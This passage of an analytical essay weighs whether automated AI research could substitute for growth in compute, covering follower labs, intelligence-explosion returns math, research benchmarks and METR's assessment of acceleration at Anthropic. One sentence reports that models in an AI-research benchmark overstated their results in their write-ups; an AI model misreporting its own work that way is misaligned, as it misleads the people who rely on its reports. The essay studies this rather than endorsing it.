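Chinese developers offer another way to test how much compute matters, because they have had far less of it than the leading American companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which is 23 times what Z.ai spent and 35 times what MiniMax spent over the entire periods that Epoch AI studied. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, including the base model, with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while GPT-4.5 took roughly 180 million.

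The gap in capability is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

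Suppose a follower has a thirtieth of the leader's compute and both grow fivefold a year. The follower then has the compute that the leader had 25 months earlier. If it also had to discover every method through its own experiments, the proportional rule would put it 25 months behind in capability. If it could use all the leader's methods immediately, it would only have to close the gap in effective compute, which would take 14 months with software progress of 3.5× a year and 10 months at 10×. Nobody has published the compute behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its developer's gap may be larger or smaller than a factor of 30. But if the gap is that large, even immediate access to every method wouldn't explain a delay as short as three months.

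Distillation probably explains much of the remainder, since a follower's own FLOP count leaves out the compute that went into the leader's answers. Published research helps too, because a follower that knows which method worked can skip most of the experiments that led to it. Even when the details are secret, a new product can show that an approach is worth trying, as o1 did for reasoning models.

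The three-month figure may also understate the gap. It comes from benchmarks, where distilled models tend to look better than they are, and it covers only publicly available models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three stronger models between July and October 2026 and hadn't released them when the report came out in November.

Having more compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Amazon owns far more chips than any Chinese start-up, yet Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Skill and priorities clearly matter too, but this doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the number of chips a company owns is a poor measure of how much compute it used for one model.

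None of this is good evidence about what would happen if the leaders' compute grew more slowly. Followers have shown that a developer can reproduce an ability with less compute once someone else has demonstrated it. The leaders have nobody to copy, and none of them has had to keep advancing while its research compute levelled off. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5, whose final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the company's total spending on research compute was still rising. If the leaders did slow down, followers would probably catch up at first, then slow down too as they ran out of new methods and outputs to learn from.

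## Whether automated AI research could replace growth in compute

If the leading companies could no longer buy much more compute, they would need better methods and would have no one to copy them from. AI systems might find those methods for them. In the most extreme version of this idea, called a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same.

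Software progress wouldn't have to accelerate to replace the next jump in compute. At the usual estimates of 3× to 10× a year, better methods and data alone would multiply effective compute 1,000-fold in three to six years. But human researchers achieved those rates while their numbers and their supply of chips were both growing. It is unclear whether automated researchers could keep up the pace with a fixed supply of chips.

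### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI system can do all the research on AI software, and its developer has a fixed number of chips. The loop then works like this:

1. The AI researchers find methods that double the software's efficiency.
2. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of more capable ones.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next doubling, which takes more work because the easiest ideas are gone.

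Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work. This depends on the returns to software research, usually written as r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes

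2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last but only 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.75, it takes 2.52 times as much work and 1.26 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 weeks | 6 months | 4 years |
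| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000×) | 2.2 years | 5 years | 17.5 years |

Taken literally, an r of 1.5 gives infinite efficiency after 29 months. That is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall below 1, but efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude first. Progress can also be substantial when r is below 1. With an r of 0.75, efficiency rises 16-fold in the first three years.

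An intelligence explosion requires AI that can already do AI research. If that takes general intelligence, the explosion would come too late to help reach it. Automated research could reduce the compute needed for general intelligence only if AI can automate AI research first, or if partial automation speeds up the research enough. Either is plausible, since AI research is mostly software work.

### Estimating the returns

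Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate r from past data:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The answer depends on what counts as an input. If software improved 3× a year while OpenAI's staff grew 1.6× and its compute 5×, r is 2.3 when only staff count and 0.7 when only compute counts. Researchers need both, and a simple way to combine them is

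research input = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

where a is the importance of labour. In an explosion on fixed hardware, only labour grows, so a × r has to exceed 1, which is harder than r alone exceeding 1. With the growth rates above, a × r comes to:

| Software progress per year | Labour and compute equally important | Labour twice as important |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 10× | 1.11 | 1.81 |

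So the two most quoted estimates of software progress fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The calculation is crude because it uses one company's staff numbers, ignores spending on data, and assumes that compute for experiments grew as fast as compute for training. But it shows that nobody can settle the question from the historical record while the rate of software progress is this uncertain.

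### Experiments need chips

An idea for a better method is of little use until someone tests it, and testing takes compute. If AI suddenly multiplied research labour tenfold, all the researchers would have to share the existing chips.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight,

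research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of labour times compute. With compute fixed, more labour has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10× labour | Speed with 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3× | 266× |

If research labour and compute are poor substitutes, even unlimited labour can only double the speed of research, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas soon cancels out that gain.

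Labour can probably substitute for some compute. A better researcher plans fewer useless experiments, catches bugs before a run starts and stops a failing run early. More efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need, if small ones are informative. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, better software doesn't increase the number a company can run.

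Figures from OpenAI suggest that experiments haven't kept up with AI labour so far. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would using AI for coding and analysis. The figures also don't show whether the experiments became larger or better chosen.

### Methods that work only at scale

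The other bottleneck is that some methods help much more in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. A company with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't see that advantage grow.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) looked at how many past advances depended on compute. His team reviewed the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek model families, then tested some of the methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, three methods that help at every scale gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. Josephson cites gains of 10–50× from the Transformer at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to methods that depend on compute.

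That share depends on how one counts. On a log scale, 3.5× makes up a quarter to a third of the combined gain. The team also ran its experiments at only one scale and relied on the literature to classify methods it couldn't test. A method can also bring larger gains at scale and still be easy to find in a small run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer gave at least a sixfold gain even in tiny models, large enough for any researcher to notice.

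Davidson had similarly objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at frontier scale as that scale grows. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at a leading company now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal most scale-dependent gains. If so, the companies could keep finding methods with such gains using the chips they already have, but they would still need larger training runs to get the full benefit.

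In November 2026, Davidson argued that scale dependence makes little difference to the case for an explosion. He accepts that it inflates estimates of r, because companies measure the value of a method after they have also scaled up. But he guesses that they compare each model with last year's methods, not with methods from a decade ago, so compute has had little time to grow in between. His invented example works like this:

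- A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.
- Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3×.
- The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that one with 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

The difference between 3.3× and 2.5× lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2, which implies an explosion, to 0.9, which doesn't. Davidson is probably right that the correction is smaller than the long historical comparisons suggest, but it could still decide the outcome if r is near the threshold. He wants companies to publish both calculations, which would help more than further argument about the past.

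Scale dependence could also make a later explosion more likely. Forethought describes groups of methods that become useful as training runs grow, and suggests that an explosion starting at 10³² FLOP might benefit from many methods that don't help at 10²⁷. In that case, a jump in compute would lead to rapid software progress.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can get more out of each experiment. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested draws conclusions from experiments it designs, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs those experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same arrangement, at least two per problem, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

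Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human experts' results with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% interval 1.15–4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If labour and compute matter equally, getting 2.3 times as much out of every experiment would make software research about 1.5 times as fast.

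Sherburn finds no such acceleration in final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be true because, when extra compute raises scores only slowly, a slightly better method matches the effect of a lot more compute. The three-month doubling time is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how quickly AI will find better methods.

The experiments are also tiny. Forty H100-hours at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3 is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. The results are good evidence that AI can save compute on small experiments, but they can't show whether it can find methods that work only in large ones.

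TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which the AI has to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already learned of the method in training.

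This is a single comparison with one paper. Most human researchers would also fail to reinvent a particular successful method on demand, and the test measures only the size of the improvement. Still, the models did badly on a test that is closer than TasteVal to what an explosion requires.

They are also worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety projects. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Safety research may be harder to judge than research that aims to lower a model's loss, but choosing the wrong projects would waste compute in any field where chips are limited.

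### Progress inside Anthropic

AI can speed up a company's research without working alone. The best evidence of how much it already has is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. About 15 staff gave interviews. According to Zvi, they described AI as mainly assisting people, with some signs that its independent work will soon matter more.

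Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result:

1. Overall progress comes from software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, and Cotra uses a range of 2–3×.
2. Software progress comes from labour and experiments. If they are equally important and experiments haven't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4–9×.
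3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is higher, perhaps 10×.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Cotra finds it striking that this agrees with her estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Cotra's result also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour is twice as important as compute, step 2 gives an increase of about 3–5×.

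The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell how much AI is speeding up the research (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He defended the redactions, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster.

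If training compute was growing 5× a year and software was improving 3× a year, effective compute was growing 15× a year. If the doubling is real, that pace has doubled on a log scale, to 225× a year. With training compute still growing 5× a year, software would have to improve 45× a year. That is faster than software and compute together were growing before, and it would cover a 1,000-fold jump in under two years.

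That doesn't mean Anthropic could stop adding chips. Its compute grew quickly throughout the period, and the share it used for experiments presumably grew too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thinks compute spending is driving Anthropic's progress, since that spending has grown even faster than the models' capabilities. METR made a narrower claim, ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It saw no sign that a shortage of data, ideas or compute would stop progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

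A single speed-up is also little evidence about r. If AI makes researchers ten times faster and then stops improving, software progress speeds up at first, then gradually slows again as ideas get harder to find. The faster pace lasts only if the AI's contribution keeps growing. Cotra expects it to, and points out that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from, especially when outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

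### The economic case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like the ones above, where 1 is the threshold, the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before, so after a six-month doubling, the next would take eight years.

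Naam also doubts that AI is close to doing the research alone. Without help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of internal research tasks, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a project that needed ten such steps in a row would succeed 22% of the time if nobody corrected the mistakes. A chart from Anthropic showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. These figures are improving quickly, and they indicate how soon the loop could start but not how strong it would be.

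On that second point, Naam mainly disputes how much extra AI researchers would add. In a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that the same doubling multiplies the rate of software improvement by 2.6. Naam's evidence from teams of agents points to much weaker returns, but most of it comes from many agents working on the same problem, whereas a company's researchers can work on many problems separately. The shared supply of chips is a better reason to expect weak returns than the difficulty of coordinating agents.

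The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With an r of 1.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 59% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because each doubling also doubles the AI workforce.

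### Why a burst could come anyway

Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. He thinks both fields contain many results that can be found through persistence and extensive knowledge, so AI could become good at AI research just as suddenly.

Pachocki makes the same comparison, expecting deep learning to have a run of discoveries like the one OpenAI's models had in mathematics, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for a long time. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", Free Press Journal reports.

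Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check quickly, a new pretraining method has to be tested in training runs, and the most important runs may have to be large. Pachocki's argument is strongest for ideas whose value can be seen in small experiments, which is also where TasteVal found AI ahead of experts. He has seen far more of the relevant evidence than outsiders, but even OpenAI credits AI with only part of its acceleration in 2026.

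A burst of this kind wouldn't require an r above 1. AI could work through a stock of overlooked ideas and raise efficiency a hundredfold before progress slowed. A single large gain might be enough to reach general intelligence.

### What each side needs to be true

General intelligence could arrive without another jump in compute if better software can supply the remaining effective compute it needs. The software gains could come from an explosion in software progress, a burst of overlooked ideas, or a few more years of progress at the recent rate. In each case, the new methods would have to work at roughly today's scale, and AI would have to save enough experimental compute to make up for the chips that companies can't buy. AI would also have to get better at choosing research problems, or people would have to keep choosing them without slowing the research much.

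Automated AI research can replace growth in compute only if it can improve the abilities that models still lack. Automated researchers make progress fastest where experiments produce a clear score, such as a lower loss. Good judgement and the ability to keep learning over months on a job are much harder to measure, so AI could speed up most of the research without removing the main obstacles to general intelligence.

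A weak feedback loop alone would not show that another jump in compute is necessary. If experiments limit progress, or if the best methods help only in much larger runs, software will improve more slowly on a fixed supply of chips, but it will still improve. A sceptic also has to show that general intelligence is too far away for slower progress to reach, or that it depends on methods that don't work at all at today's scale. The Transformer's history only partly supports the second claim, since its advantage was already visible in small models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be a better example, because it probably fails in models below a certain size.

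It will probably be hard to test soon whether automated AI research could replace growth in compute. If there were a burst of advances in 2027, training compute would probably still be growing fast, making it difficult to separate the effects of the two.
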